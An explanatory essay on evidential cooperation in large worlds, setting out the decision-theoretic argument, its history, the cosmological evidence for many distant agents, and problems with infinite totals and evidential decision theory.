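# Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds

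## What is evidential cooperation in large worlds?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal about how to act if the universe contains a great many agents whom we can never contact or affect. Some of those agents probably reason about decisions much as we do but want different things. According to ECL, we should give weight to what they want, because doing so is evidence that they give weight to what we want. Caspar Oesterheld set out the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) under an earlier name, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), and presented it as having strong implications for how to do the most good.

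A "large world" is any universe or multiverse with very many agents who cannot affect one another, such as a set of parallel universes or a single infinite space. These agents cannot communicate or check whether the others are cooperating. The argument for cooperating anyway comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and is easiest to follow in a small game with money.

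### The donation game

Twenty people receive the same letter. Each must reply with C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", without contacting the others. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. Everyone cares only about her own bank balance. The players also learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think about strange problems like this one in similar ways.

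| | The other 19 all cooperate | The other 19 all defect |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $38 | $0 |
| She defects | $43 | $5 |

The $38 is nineteen gifts of $2, and the lone defector's $43 is the same nineteen gifts plus her own $5. More generally, if *k* of the others cooperate, a player gets 2*k* dollars by cooperating and 2*k* + 5 by defecting. Defecting pays $5 more whatever the others do, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. But if all twenty players defect for this reason, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each by cooperating.

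This is a one-shot version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. "One-shot" means that the players choose only once, so nobody can build a reputation or punish a defector in a later round.

Oesterheld's argument for cooperating starts with a case in which the other nineteen players are exact copies of the first, with deterministic brains, deciding in exactly the same circumstances. Defecting still dominates, but the copies cannot choose differently from one another, so $43 and $0 are no longer possible results. Each player gets $38 if they all cooperate or $5 if they all defect. Now suppose one copy has forgotten a childhood memory, another plays better basketball, and a third got the letter in a different typeface. These differences have nothing to do with how anyone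 thinks about the game, so it would be odd if they changed the verdict. As the differences grow, the link between the players' choices weakens, but a player's own choice is still evidence of what the others will choose.

Decision theories disagree about whether she should act on that information. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In this game the numbers are dollars. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among many agents, describes EDT as taking the action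 that would be the best news to learn one has performed.

In the donation game the two rules lead to different sums. A causal decision theorist reasons that her postcard cannot alter anyone else's. If each of the others cooperates with some fixed probability *q*, she expects 38*q* dollars from cooperating and 38*q* + 5 from defecting, and so she defects. An evidential decision theorist uses two probabilities. She writes P(C|C) for the chance that another player cooperates given that she does, and P(C|D) for the chance that the other cooperates given that she defects. Then:

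- cooperating is worth 38 × P(C|C);
- defecting is worth 38 × P(C|D) + 5.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when P(C|C) − P(C|D) is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. This difference is the decision correlation, and most of the rest of the theory of ECL depends on its size. If the two probabilities are 60% and 40%, the expected payoff is $22.80 for cooperating and $20.20 for defecting. If they are 55% and 45%, it is $20.90 for cooperating and $22.10 for defecting. So the players don't need to be copies or even close to it, but a vague resemblance may well not be enough.

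### Hofstadter's contest

The game is a simplified form of a contest that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran among twenty friends for his June 1983 *Scientific American* column. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints the column with the letter he sent them. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) once, and that choice applied against each of the nineteen others. If two friends both cooperated, each got $3, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected, while a lone defector would have earned $95.

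Hofstadter thought the answer was C, and he called the reasoning that leads there superrationality. He compared it to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Likewise, if reason alone determines what to do in the contest, it determines the same choice for all twenty players, so each only has to ask whether she prefers that everyone choose C or that everyone choose D. He held that this is true even if the other players' replies are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 doesn't change what other children have already written, but she should now expect them to have written 39 too.

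His friends mostly disagreed. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. The physicist Sidney Nagel said he lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Several of the cooperators had reasons nothing like Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

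The fourteen-to-six vote matters for ECL, even though it doesn't settle what is rational, because the argument only links people who actually reason along these lines, and hardly any of these twenty clever people did. Oesterheld reaches roughly the same conclusion, that people who take such reasoning seriously probably do not correlate strongly with the average person. But he also cites contrary evidence from prisoner's dilemma experiments that go back to Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. People defected 97% of the time when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that the other player had cooperated, and 63% when told nothing. One would expect this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, since they no longer need that evidence once they know what the other player chose. Oesterheld acknowledges that the standard explanation is that people are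 being irrational.

Language models also give conflicting answers to this problem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports on models that played a one-shot dilemma after learning how similar the other player was. At 80% similarity, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in one sample, reasoning that the other player would probably reach the same conclusion, which made cooperating worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. In another sample it defected, reasoning that both players would see that defection dominates. At 100% similarity, it granted that the two players reason identically but still gave the same dominance argument.

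Hofstadter's version of the argument assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is too. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, because similarity comes in degrees and we have no assurance that distant strangers are rational.

### From twenty players to a large world

As Oesterheld says, the argument rarely has much force on Earth. People usually meet more than once and can reward or punish each other, so ordinary cooperation is enough. They also tend to have good independent evidence about what others will do, and their own choice adds little to it. There are also comparatively few people. In a large world, by contrast, we have no information about what a particular distant agent has decided and no way to reward her, and there may be so many such agents that a slight correlation with each adds up to a great deal.

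Value systems, meaning what agents want the world to be like, take the place of the money. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where very little of it is left. Left to herself, she would work on reducing it further, which would gain her 1 unit of utility. With the same effort, she could help bring about a happy society that makes art, does science and trades, which would be worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about those things.

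An agent somewhere else cares about art and about things being interesting. Her world is already nearly as interesting as it can get, but it also contains wars, loneliness, wild animal suffering and blood sports. She could reduce all of these while setting back her own aims only slightly, but those aims give her no reason to do so.

Suppose the second agent's figures are the same as the first's, 1 and 100. If both act only for their own values, each gets 1, and if both help the other's values, each gets 100. If only one helps, she gets nothing and the other gets 101. The payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. Here, "cooperate" means acting partly for other agents' values, and "defect" means acting only for one's own. If we consider only these two agents, a decision correlation of just over 0.01 would make cooperation the better choice for an evidential decision theorist.

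The figures are made up, and they assume that we can compare one agent's units of utility with another's, which Oesterheld admits is difficult. The example also simplifies the proposal, which does not require the suffering reducer to find the art lover and bargain with her in particular. Lukas Gloor, who wrote a short introduction to the idea in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering), stresses that she should help whichever value system she can help most. She hopes that the agents best placed to help her own value system will follow the same reasoning and do so.

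### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. **Many agents exist beyond our reach.** The universe or multiverse holds a very large number of agents whom nothing we do can affect. The number matters because our link with any one of them may be faint. With only a few such agents, the ordinary causal effects of our acts could easily outweigh anything we learn about theirs.

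2. **The evidence from one's own choice counts.** A rational agent considers what her choice indicates about the choices of others as well as what it brings about. A strict causal decision theorist gets off here.

3. **Our choices correlate with those of agents who have other values.** A correlation with agents who share our values does not help, because they are already working for what we want. It can even count against cooperating: if we turn aside from our own goals, that is evidence that they turn aside too.

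4. **Those agents care about our region and we care about theirs.** Someone who wants art only on her own planet gains nothing from art on ours, and we cannot do her a favour from here. The same goes for us if we are indifferent to what happens in places we will never see.

5. **Each can help the others cheaply.** There have to be cases like the one above, where a small sacrifice by one value system's lights is a large benefit by another's. Diminishing returns are the most obvious source of them. The helper also needs at least a rough idea of what the others want.

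6. **The cooperators can find a common compromise.** They cannot negotiate, so each must work out alone what mix of goals they are all to serve, and the answers must more or less agree. Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the choice among possible compromises as a bargaining problem.

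We should therefore act on the compromise by pursuing the common mix of goals in our part of the universe, instead of only our own goals.

Premises 1 to 3 are meant to show that if we cooperate, we should expect more cooperation from others. Premises 4 to 6 are meant to show that we would gain more from their cooperation than we would lose by cooperating ourselves. The argument needs both groups, because a sceptic can accept its claims about physics and decision theory and still think that nobody out there can benefit us, or that we have no idea how to benefit them.

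The premises also need quite different kinds of support. Cosmologists can offer some evidence on the first, and philosophers have long disputed the second. The third is harder to classify because it concerns how minds that nobody has observed make decisions, and even sympathetic writers are cautious about it. Gloor calls it far from trivial to assume that our decisions predict those of agents who reason as we do but want different things, and he leaves open whether the idea can guide action at all.

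### Where the idea came from

The central argument is older than its use in cosmology. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport made it in *Two-Person Game Theory* in 1966, though he didn't argue for it very strongly, and the philosopher Lawrence Davis discussed it in a 1977 article. Hofstadter's column named the argument and brought it to a wide audience.

John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, moved it to a stranger setting. He imagines crossing a plain, coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror, and feeling flesh when he pushes a hand against it. The universe is symmetric, and the flesh belongs to a double who does whatever he does. Leslie asks whether this gives him twice the power he thought he had. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) gave what Oesterheld considers the most thorough account of superrationality before his own, and argued that superrationality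 could serve as a basis for morality. The book also covers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly splits into branches, but doesn't connect the two subjects.

A few earlier writers came close to the idea. In essays from 2010, Paul Almond considered how a civilisation might exploit the correlation between its own decisions and those of other civilisations, for instance when deciding whether to run simulated worlds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in 2014 that building our AI to allow cooperation with other civilisations might make them more likely to do the same. Oesterheld lists both as side remarks or special applications. He traces his own version to a conversation with Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse, which led to a paper of about a hundred pages.

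By 2023 the name had changed to "evidential cooperation in large worlds", which is more accurate because Oesterheld had always used "multiverse" loosely enough to include one very big universe. The new name also distinguishes the idea from acausal trade, in which agents without contact model or simulate each other and base their actions on what they find. ECL requires only that the agents be similar, not that they simulate each other.

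Treutlein wrote the first formal model in 2018 and published a revised version in 2023. Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) began a series of posts on what would follow in practice if the argument were sound. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred published an explainer in February 2024, along with replies to common objections. The most pointed criticism so far is Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), which challenges premise 3 by arguing that we should plausibly expect agents to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not.

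Few people have ever worked on ECL. CLR's *Overview* of the research lists nothing between 2018 and 2023, and now carries a notice that ECL is not one of the group's current priorities. Some of the people most involved have turned to the related problem of how AI systems reason about decisions like those in the donation game. On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, Nguyen, Oesterheld and Emery Cooper asked for money to study and improve that reasoning. Thomas Larsen, one of the donors, thought the team was excellent but fairly likely to make no progress, and was unsure whether progress would be good. The project raised $80,050, according to Nguyen's account page.

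All three now work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) presents a set of tests for reasoning about questions that no experiment can settle. One of the tests contains 407 questions about faithful predictions of a model's own behaviour and about interactions with copies or near copies of itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. A further 130 questions test which decision theory a model favours, rather than how well it can work out what each theory implies.

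Interest in ECL continues on a small scale. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, which analyses how future people might jointly pay for things they value on moral grounds, tentatively suggests encouraging it. The *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* page on the discussion forum LessWrong lists a post from October 2025 by Jim Buhler, who thinks ECL should not change which causes people prioritise, and three from March and April 2026. In the latest, Zach Stein-Perlman proposes that each universe should specialise in the goods it is comparatively best at producing.

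## Does the universe hold enough agents like us?

The argument's first premise is that there are very many agents we cannot affect. For ECL to work, many of them must also think about decisions roughly as we do but want different things. Nobody has observed such an agent, so the case for the premise rests on theories that imply a universe much larger than the part we can see. There are several such theories, and only one has to be true for the premise to hold.

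### Infinite space

Infinite space is the least exotic way the universe could hold enough agents like us. In *Parallel Universes*, a survey of theories that imply other universes, Tegmark (2003) derives a vast population of distant agents from the assumptions that space is infinite and that matter fills it fairly evenly. We can see about 4 × 10^26 metres in any direction, because light from farther away has not had time to reach us. Beyond that distance there would be infinitely many regions of the same size, with the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. If those conditions vary at random, everything that could have happened here happens somewhere.

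Tegmark estimates the distance to the nearest exact duplicate of our region by counting the ways such a region could be arranged. It has room for about 10^115 protons, and if each position is either full or empty, there are 2^(10^115) possible arrangements. That puts the nearest duplicate roughly 10^(10^115) metres away. He estimates that the nearest identical copy of any given person is about 10^(10^29) metres away, though probably much closer. Agents who merely reason as we do must be closer and more common than exact copies.

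There is good evidence that matter is spread evenly. The amount of matter in spheres of radius 10^25 metres varies by only about 1%. The cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can detect, varies by about one part in 100,000 on the largest visible scales. It would be a strange coincidence if the galaxies stopped just beyond where we can see. The evidence that space continues well beyond our horizon is much stronger than the evidence that it never ends, although Tegmark calls the infinite model uncontroversial and repeats the claim in his later paper *The Mathematical Universe* (2007).

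### What a flat universe shows

Cosmologists describe the curvature of space with a number, Ω_K. If Ω_K is zero, space is flat and the geometry taught in schools applies. If it is negative, space curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere and is finite. If it is positive, space curves the other way and is called "open". In their simplest forms, flat and open universes are both infinite.

Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined the microwave background with distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies and quasars. They found Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which slightly favours an open universe but is only about two standard errors from flat. This preference may not last. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) puts it at 2.4 standard errors, but cites an analysis that treats the microwave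 background differently and finds less than two. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) points out that 2018 data from the Planck satellite, on their own, had suggested a closed universe. Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025), in *It's All 0k*, note that the preference for curvature disappears if dark energy is allowed to change over time.

A universe that looks flat could still be finite, because no measurement can rule out a very slight curvature. If Ω_K were −0.0001, just within two standard errors of the latest figure, the radius of curvature would be 100 Hubble lengths, using Chen and Zaldarriaga's formula of 1/√|Ω_K|. A Hubble length is about 14 billion light-years. The universe's total volume would be 2π² × 100³, or about 20 million cubic Hubble lengths. The part we can see has a radius of about 3.1 Hubble lengths and a volume of about 125 cubic Hubble lengths, so the whole universe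 would have about 160,000 times the volume we can observe.

Even perfectly flat space could be finite, since curvature does not determine how space connects to itself. In some video games, a player who leaves the screen on the right comes back on the left, although the screen is flat. *Probing the Universe's Topology through a Quantum System?* (2025) counts eighteen possible forms of flat space, ten of them finite. If our space were finite and small enough, we would see matching circles in the microwave background, and nobody has found any. But according to *The Topology of the Universe* (2026), searches can reach only slightly past the visible universe. Their results also depend on where we are, because the shortest loop around the universe can be up to six times shorter than the shortest loop that passes through us.

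So observation cannot establish that space is infinite. ECL does not strictly require infinite space, since a finite universe with enough agents would suffice.

### Inflation, cycles and branching worlds

Most cosmologists think the very early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion. Inflation explains why space looks so flat and uniform. In most versions it is eternal, meaning that it never stops everywhere at once. It ends in some places, which become universes like ours, while quantum fluctuations keep the space between them inflating.

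In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin argue that each place where inflation has ended is infinite on the inside. If they are right, infinite space follows from inflation, a theory that has other evidence behind it. They also argue that only finitely many histories can unfold in a region the size of ours. They divide the region's space and time into small cells, and the range of each physical quantity into bins. Quantum mechanics limits how fine the cells and bins can be, so there are at most about e^(10^244) combinations.

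Infinitely many regions therefore share a finite number of histories. Because the regions develop independently, every possible history occurs infinitely often with probability 1, according to *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, which Vilenkin co-wrote. Garriga and Vilenkin call their argument plausible but far from a rigorous proof. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) lists the argument's assumptions, including that space is infinite and homogeneous and that each region has finite energy.

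Better curvature measurements could help test this theory. Chen and Zaldarriaga say that the slight negative curvature in current data, if real, would rule out one form of eternal inflation, in which fluctuations in a slowly changing field keep inflation going. Negative curvature would still fit a universe that began as a bubble inside inflating space. Positive curvature, which would mean a closed universe, would be hard to reconcile with inflation at all. Firm evidence of it would therefore count against both infinite space and eternal inflation.

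A cyclic universe expands, collapses and starts again without end. Even a small one could produce any number of civilisations in different cycles. Oesterheld includes this possibility, and Tegmark mentions a version from 2002, but neither offers evidence for it.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, has more support. Tegmark argues that the basic equations imply branching and that no experiment has contradicted them. Oesterheld cites informal polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted the interpretation. In *One world versus many*, Kent (2013) argues that no version of the interpretation explains why experiments show the probabilities they do. He also says that physicists have never reached a consensus that the approach works or that it has been refuted.

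Branches that split from ours a moment ago are of little use to ECL because they contain near copies of us with our values, though these copies may give even causal decision theorists some reason to cooperate. Branches that split off long ago are more useful. Tegmark argues that the early fluctuations that made distant regions differ were quantum events, so the branches contain the same variety of histories as an infinite space. If he is right, many-worlds would supply agents with different values even in a small universe.

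The most speculative view, which philosophers call modal realism, is that every possible world exists. In Tegmark's version, every mathematical structure is physically real, which would explain why mathematics describes nature so well and why our universe follows these equations and not others. This view also creates problems for ECL, discussed below.

### Why we have seen nobody else

We have found no sign of extraterrestrial life, but this does not refute the premise, which concerns agents too far away for us to detect. It may mean that intelligent life is rare. Even if only one region in 10^1000 contained a civilisation, though, an infinite universe would still contain infinitely many civilisations. *The cosmological model of eternal inflation* applies the same reasoning to the origin of life: even if the machinery that copies genes and builds proteins could arise only by an extraordinary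 fluke, it would arise in infinitely many regions.

Rarity matters much more if the universe is finite. Tegmark thinks there are probably at least 10^20 habitable planets in the part we can see, but nobody knows how often such planets produce anyone who thinks about decision theory. In the closed universe described above, which has 160,000 regions, we should expect to be alone if intelligent life arises in one region in a million. So a finite universe may not hold enough agents like us, even if it is larger than the part we can see.

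### Acting as if the world is large

Oesterheld also gives a prudential argument that doesn't require confidence about any of this. Even if we think there is only a 50% chance that other civilisations exist, our decisions matter much more if they do, because more agents correlate with us. We should therefore base our decisions mainly on the case where they exist.

Cooperating can be worthwhile even if a large world is very unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to a large world with a million agents who could help her values, and 99% to a world with none. Cooperating lowers her utility by 1 unit either way. In the large world, each agent's cooperation is worth 100 units to her, and the correlation between her decision and each of theirs is only 0.001. Her cooperating then raises the benefit she expects from them by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 100 = 100,000 units. Multiplied by the 1% probability,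 that is an expected gain of 1,000 units, compared with the 1 unit she gives up.

However, the large world may also contain agents who share her values, and she would lose out when they cooperate. Suppose there are a million of them, each giving up 1 unit by cooperating. If her correlation with them is 0.01, she should expect to lose 10,000 units through them, and cooperating still leaves her much better off. If it is 0.2, she should expect to lose 200,000, and cooperating makes her worse off. A larger world increases her gains and losses in proportion, so it cannot turn a net loss into a net gain. The prudential argument can therefore outweigh doubts about cosmology, but not doubts about whom we correlate with.

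The argument for acting as if the universe is very large resembles a wager that some philosophers make between decision theories. Both invite the objection that a small chance of enormous stakes should not dictate what we do, but the chance that the universe is very large is not small.

Oesterheld notes that an average utilitarian, who wants the average welfare of everyone to be as high as possible, may instead do best to act as if the universe is small. Suppose an act raises the welfare of everyone on Earth by 1 unit. If we are the only civilisation, the average rises by 1. Now suppose there are vastly many civilisations of the same size, that one in a thousand correlates with ours, and that the decision correlation is 0.01. Our act is then evidence of a rise in the average of only 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, however many civilisations there are. If an average utilitarian thinks the two worlds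 equally likely, the small one, where there is nobody to cooperate with, matters about 100,000 times as much to her decision.

Treutlein excludes such people from most of his results by assuming additive separability, meaning that each region adds to a value system's total independently of what happens in other regions. The assumption also excludes anyone for whom a good has diminishing returns across the whole universe. For example, someone who wants great music to exist, but cares less about each additional symphony, gains little from distant composers if the universe already has many of them.

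### When the totals are infinite

These calculations, like Oesterheld's and Treutlein's, all assume a finite number of agents. Treutlein admits that this is a problem, because if the universe is large enough for ECL, it is most likely infinite.

If there are infinitely many agents, comparing outcomes by their total value no longer works. In the earlier example, each agent gets 1 if everyone defects and 100 if everyone cooperates. Over infinitely many agents, both totals are infinite, and by the standard rules for infinite quantities they are the same size, so cooperation seems to gain nothing. And if the universe contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined even before anyone acts.

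An infinite total is a problem for anyone who wants to improve the universe as a whole, since curing one person, or a billion, does not change it. ECL differs in that our choice is evidence about infinitely many other choices, and so about an infinite amount of value. Oesterheld calls this "class action", a term he takes from Nick Bostrom. He is unsure whether it makes the problem harder or is a step towards solving it, but he expects a solution to preserve most of the conclusions that hold in the finite case. Treutlein also thinks it plausible that his own conclusions would survive.

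Treutlein's formula gives some support to this hope. In his model, an agent's expected utility is *u* + (*n* − 1)*v*, where *u* is what she produces for herself, *n* is the number of agents, and *v* is the average amount she expects from each of the others. Dividing by *n* does not change which act is best. As *n* grows, *u*/*n* shrinks towards zero and the result approaches *v*. Instead of the infinite totals, we could therefore compare the averages, which are 100 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects.

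But under this repair, an act with purely local effects has no value, however much good it does, because it cannot change an average over infinitely many agents. The prudential argument also fails, since a large world no longer counts for more than a small one. A satisfactory theory of infinite ethics would have to rank the two outcomes correctly without these consequences.

For ECL to work in an infinite universe, a method for comparing infinite totals would have to count value that we do not cause. Some proposals avoid the infinities by considering only an act's causal effects, which excludes all the gains expected from ECL. Giving less weight to distant events could make the totals finite, but help from agents 10^(10^29) metres away would then be worth almost nothing to us.

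We also need a way to measure how common each kind of agent is, because a compromise between value systems depends on how many agents hold each one. Proportions in an infinite collection depend on the order of counting. Half of the whole numbers are even if we count 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but two thirds are even if we count two even numbers for every odd one (2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on), even though we still include every number. In ordinary infinite space, we can count outwards in ever larger spheres, but there is no agreed order for eternal inflation. Tegmark calls this the measure problem and considers it severe for every kind of multiverse except plain infinite space.

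Treutlein is more worried that agents and their values might vary continuously, in which case no list could include them all. Grouping similar agents together might be a good enough approximation, but he thinks entirely new problems could appear. If Garriga and Vilenkin are right that a region has only finitely many possible histories, regions like ours may contain only finitely many kinds of agent, which would make this less of a concern.

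If modal realism is true, every possible world exists, so some worlds contain agents who cooperate and others contain agents who defect, whatever we choose. Our choice cannot change which worlds exist, and it cannot be evidence about which ones exist, because we already know that they all do. Oesterheld concedes that no act then seems better than any other.

Every possible history may also occur in infinite space, but some occur in a larger share of regions than others, and our choice can be evidence about those shares. A modal realist would need a similar weighting of worlds, perhaps one that favours simpler worlds, and a reason to care about it. The many-worlds interpretation also needs weights, but Kent uses simplified models to argue that branches can have weights that play no part in rational decisions.

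## Which decision theories recommend cooperating with agents we cannot affect?

ECL needs a decision theory that takes into account what an agent's choice indicates about the choices of similar agents. Someone who ignores this evidence has no reason to cooperate with those agents, even if the universe is full of them. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether such evidence should affect decisions, and the disagreement is clearest when the other agent is an exact copy.

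### Playing against a copy

Two players who know that they reason in the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. In one version, the *Psychological Twin Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the payoffs to the first player are:

| | Her copy cooperates | Her copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal and evidential decision theorists both choose the act with the highest expected value, but they calculate it with different probabilities. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, write the two rules in much this way, where A is an act, the O's are its possible outcomes and V(O) is the value of an outcome:

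- evidential expected value of A = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)
- causal expected value of A = Σ P(A ⇒ O) × V(O)

P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O given that the agent performs act A. P(A ⇒ O) is the probability that O would happen if she performed A. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

If the copy is exact and both players are deterministic, the copy is certain to do whatever the player does. By the evidential formula, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so she cooperates. For a causal decision theorist, the copy cooperates with some probability *q* that does not depend on what she does:

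- cooperating is worth 1,000,000*q*;
- defecting is worth 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), which equals 1,000,000*q* + 1,000.

Defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating for every value of *q*. She defects, knowing that her copy will too and that they will get $1,000 each.

The evidential result survives a good deal of dissimilarity. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the decision correlation is above 0.001.

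The causal formula has its own difficulty. It relies on statements about what would happen if the agent did something she may not do, and philosophers have never agreed on how to interpret them. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes to express both theories using structural equation models, in which an equation gives each variable as a function of its causes. That would make the dispute more precise, but a shared notation cannot determine which probabilities an agent should use.

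### The case for defecting

The causal theorist's best argument is that nothing we do now can change what a distant agent does. Suppose a friend could see what distant agents choose. If the agents cooperate, the friend would advise us to defect, since we would get their help without giving up anything to help them. If the agents defect, the friend would give the same advice. We know the advice before we hear it, so it seems we should follow it.

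An evidential decision theorist can accept, as Oesterheld does, that the friend's advice is good for people who know what the friend knows, but we don't know it. In the game against an exact copy, the friend's reasoning also relies on outcomes that cannot occur, such as the $1,001,000 payoff.

Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that "defecting is better either way" justifies defecting only if the probability of each case is independent of the act. Causal theorists mean causal independence, while evidential theorists mean that the act gives no information about which case is real. Each side's argument therefore has little force for anyone who does not already agree with that side about which kind of independence matters.

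Evidential theorists also point out that people who reason evidentially do better in these games. David Lewis called this the "why ain'cha rich?" objection to CDT. Causal theorists reply that the games reward irrational people, and that every cooperator would have had $1,000 more if she had defected. Spohn writes in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that this reply convinced him for decades, until it began to sound "self-pitying".

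Philosophers usually have this argument about Newcomb's problem, in which someone can take either a closed box alone or the closed box plus a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box if he expected her to take only that, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem in 1969, found that people "seem to divide almost evenly" and that each half thinks the other is being silly (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). The prisoner's dilemma against a copy is roughly the same problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction and cooperating in place of taking one box.

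Philosophers were still split in the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, of the 1,071 who answered and knew the problem well enough, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31% towards taking one. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the figures down by field, shows less division among 48 decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that only 23% of invited philosophers completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. Even so, most of those who know the arguments best seem to reject premise 2, at least in the form that EDT gives it.

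### Cooperating without evidential decision theory

An agent can reject EDT and still cooperate with a copy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes that an agent treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Two copies compute the same function, so they get $1,000,000 each if it returns "cooperate" and $1,000 each if it returns "defect". A functional decision theorist therefore cooperates.

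*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, describes functional decision theory (FDT) as similar in structure to CDT, except that it counts logical connections as well as causal ones. They concede that this brings new conceptual problems. One is that the agent has to work out what would follow if a mathematical function returned a value that it does not return, which is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. There is no agreed way to do this. Applying FDT to ECL raises a further problem, because distant aliens are unlikely to compute exactly the same function as we do. FDT would therefore need a way to determine how much a partial resemblance counts.

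According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, the intuition behind functional decision theory (FDT) is that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. Causal decision theorists judge each act separately, given the situation the agent is already in. So anyone who wasn't persuaded by the "why ain'cha rich?" argument probably won't be persuaded by FDT either.

Spohn reaches similar conclusions using only causal reasoning. His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her sick for a few hours. A brain scan at midnight determines whether she gets the money, so by noon she has no reason to drink. But if she can foresee this, it's hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink it.

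Spohn's solution is to treat the decision as an event separate from the act, with its own effects. If she makes up her mind before midnight and refuses to reconsider, her decision causes both the payment and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then the best decision by ordinary causal standards. Likewise, if someone facing Newcomb's problem was committed to taking one box all along, her commitment caused both the prediction and the act. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to say she was committed before she had thought about the problem, and he calls this the weak part of his account.

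The approach also works if the copy is made after the original commits to cooperating, because her commitment then causes both players to cooperate. Spohn applied related ideas to games in his work on "dependency equilibria". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes these equilibria as allowing for causal links between the players' decision processes.

Oesterheld lists Spohn's theory among those that support superrationality, but it doesn't obviously support ECL. Our decisions cause nothing in a civilisation beyond our horizon. Perhaps some earlier event influenced both our decision and theirs, but Spohn agrees that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational if the prediction and the decision merely share an earlier cause. FDT seems better suited to distant agents because it does not need any causal link.

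### The medical objection

The best-known objection to EDT is that it leads people to avoid harmless or even healthy things because they are signs of disease. Oesterheld discusses an example from Yudkowsky, in which a gene called CGTA makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses. The death rates are:

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
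| Does not chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk by ten percentage points for people with the gene and by three for everyone else, so everyone should chew. Suppose that 90% of chewers have the gene and only 10% of non-chewers do. Then about 81% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 20% of non-chewers. If someone treats these figures as the probabilities of dying given her own choice, she will give up gum and increase her risk. The worry for ECL is that cooperating with distant agents is the same mistake, because we would give something up to get good news without making anything better.

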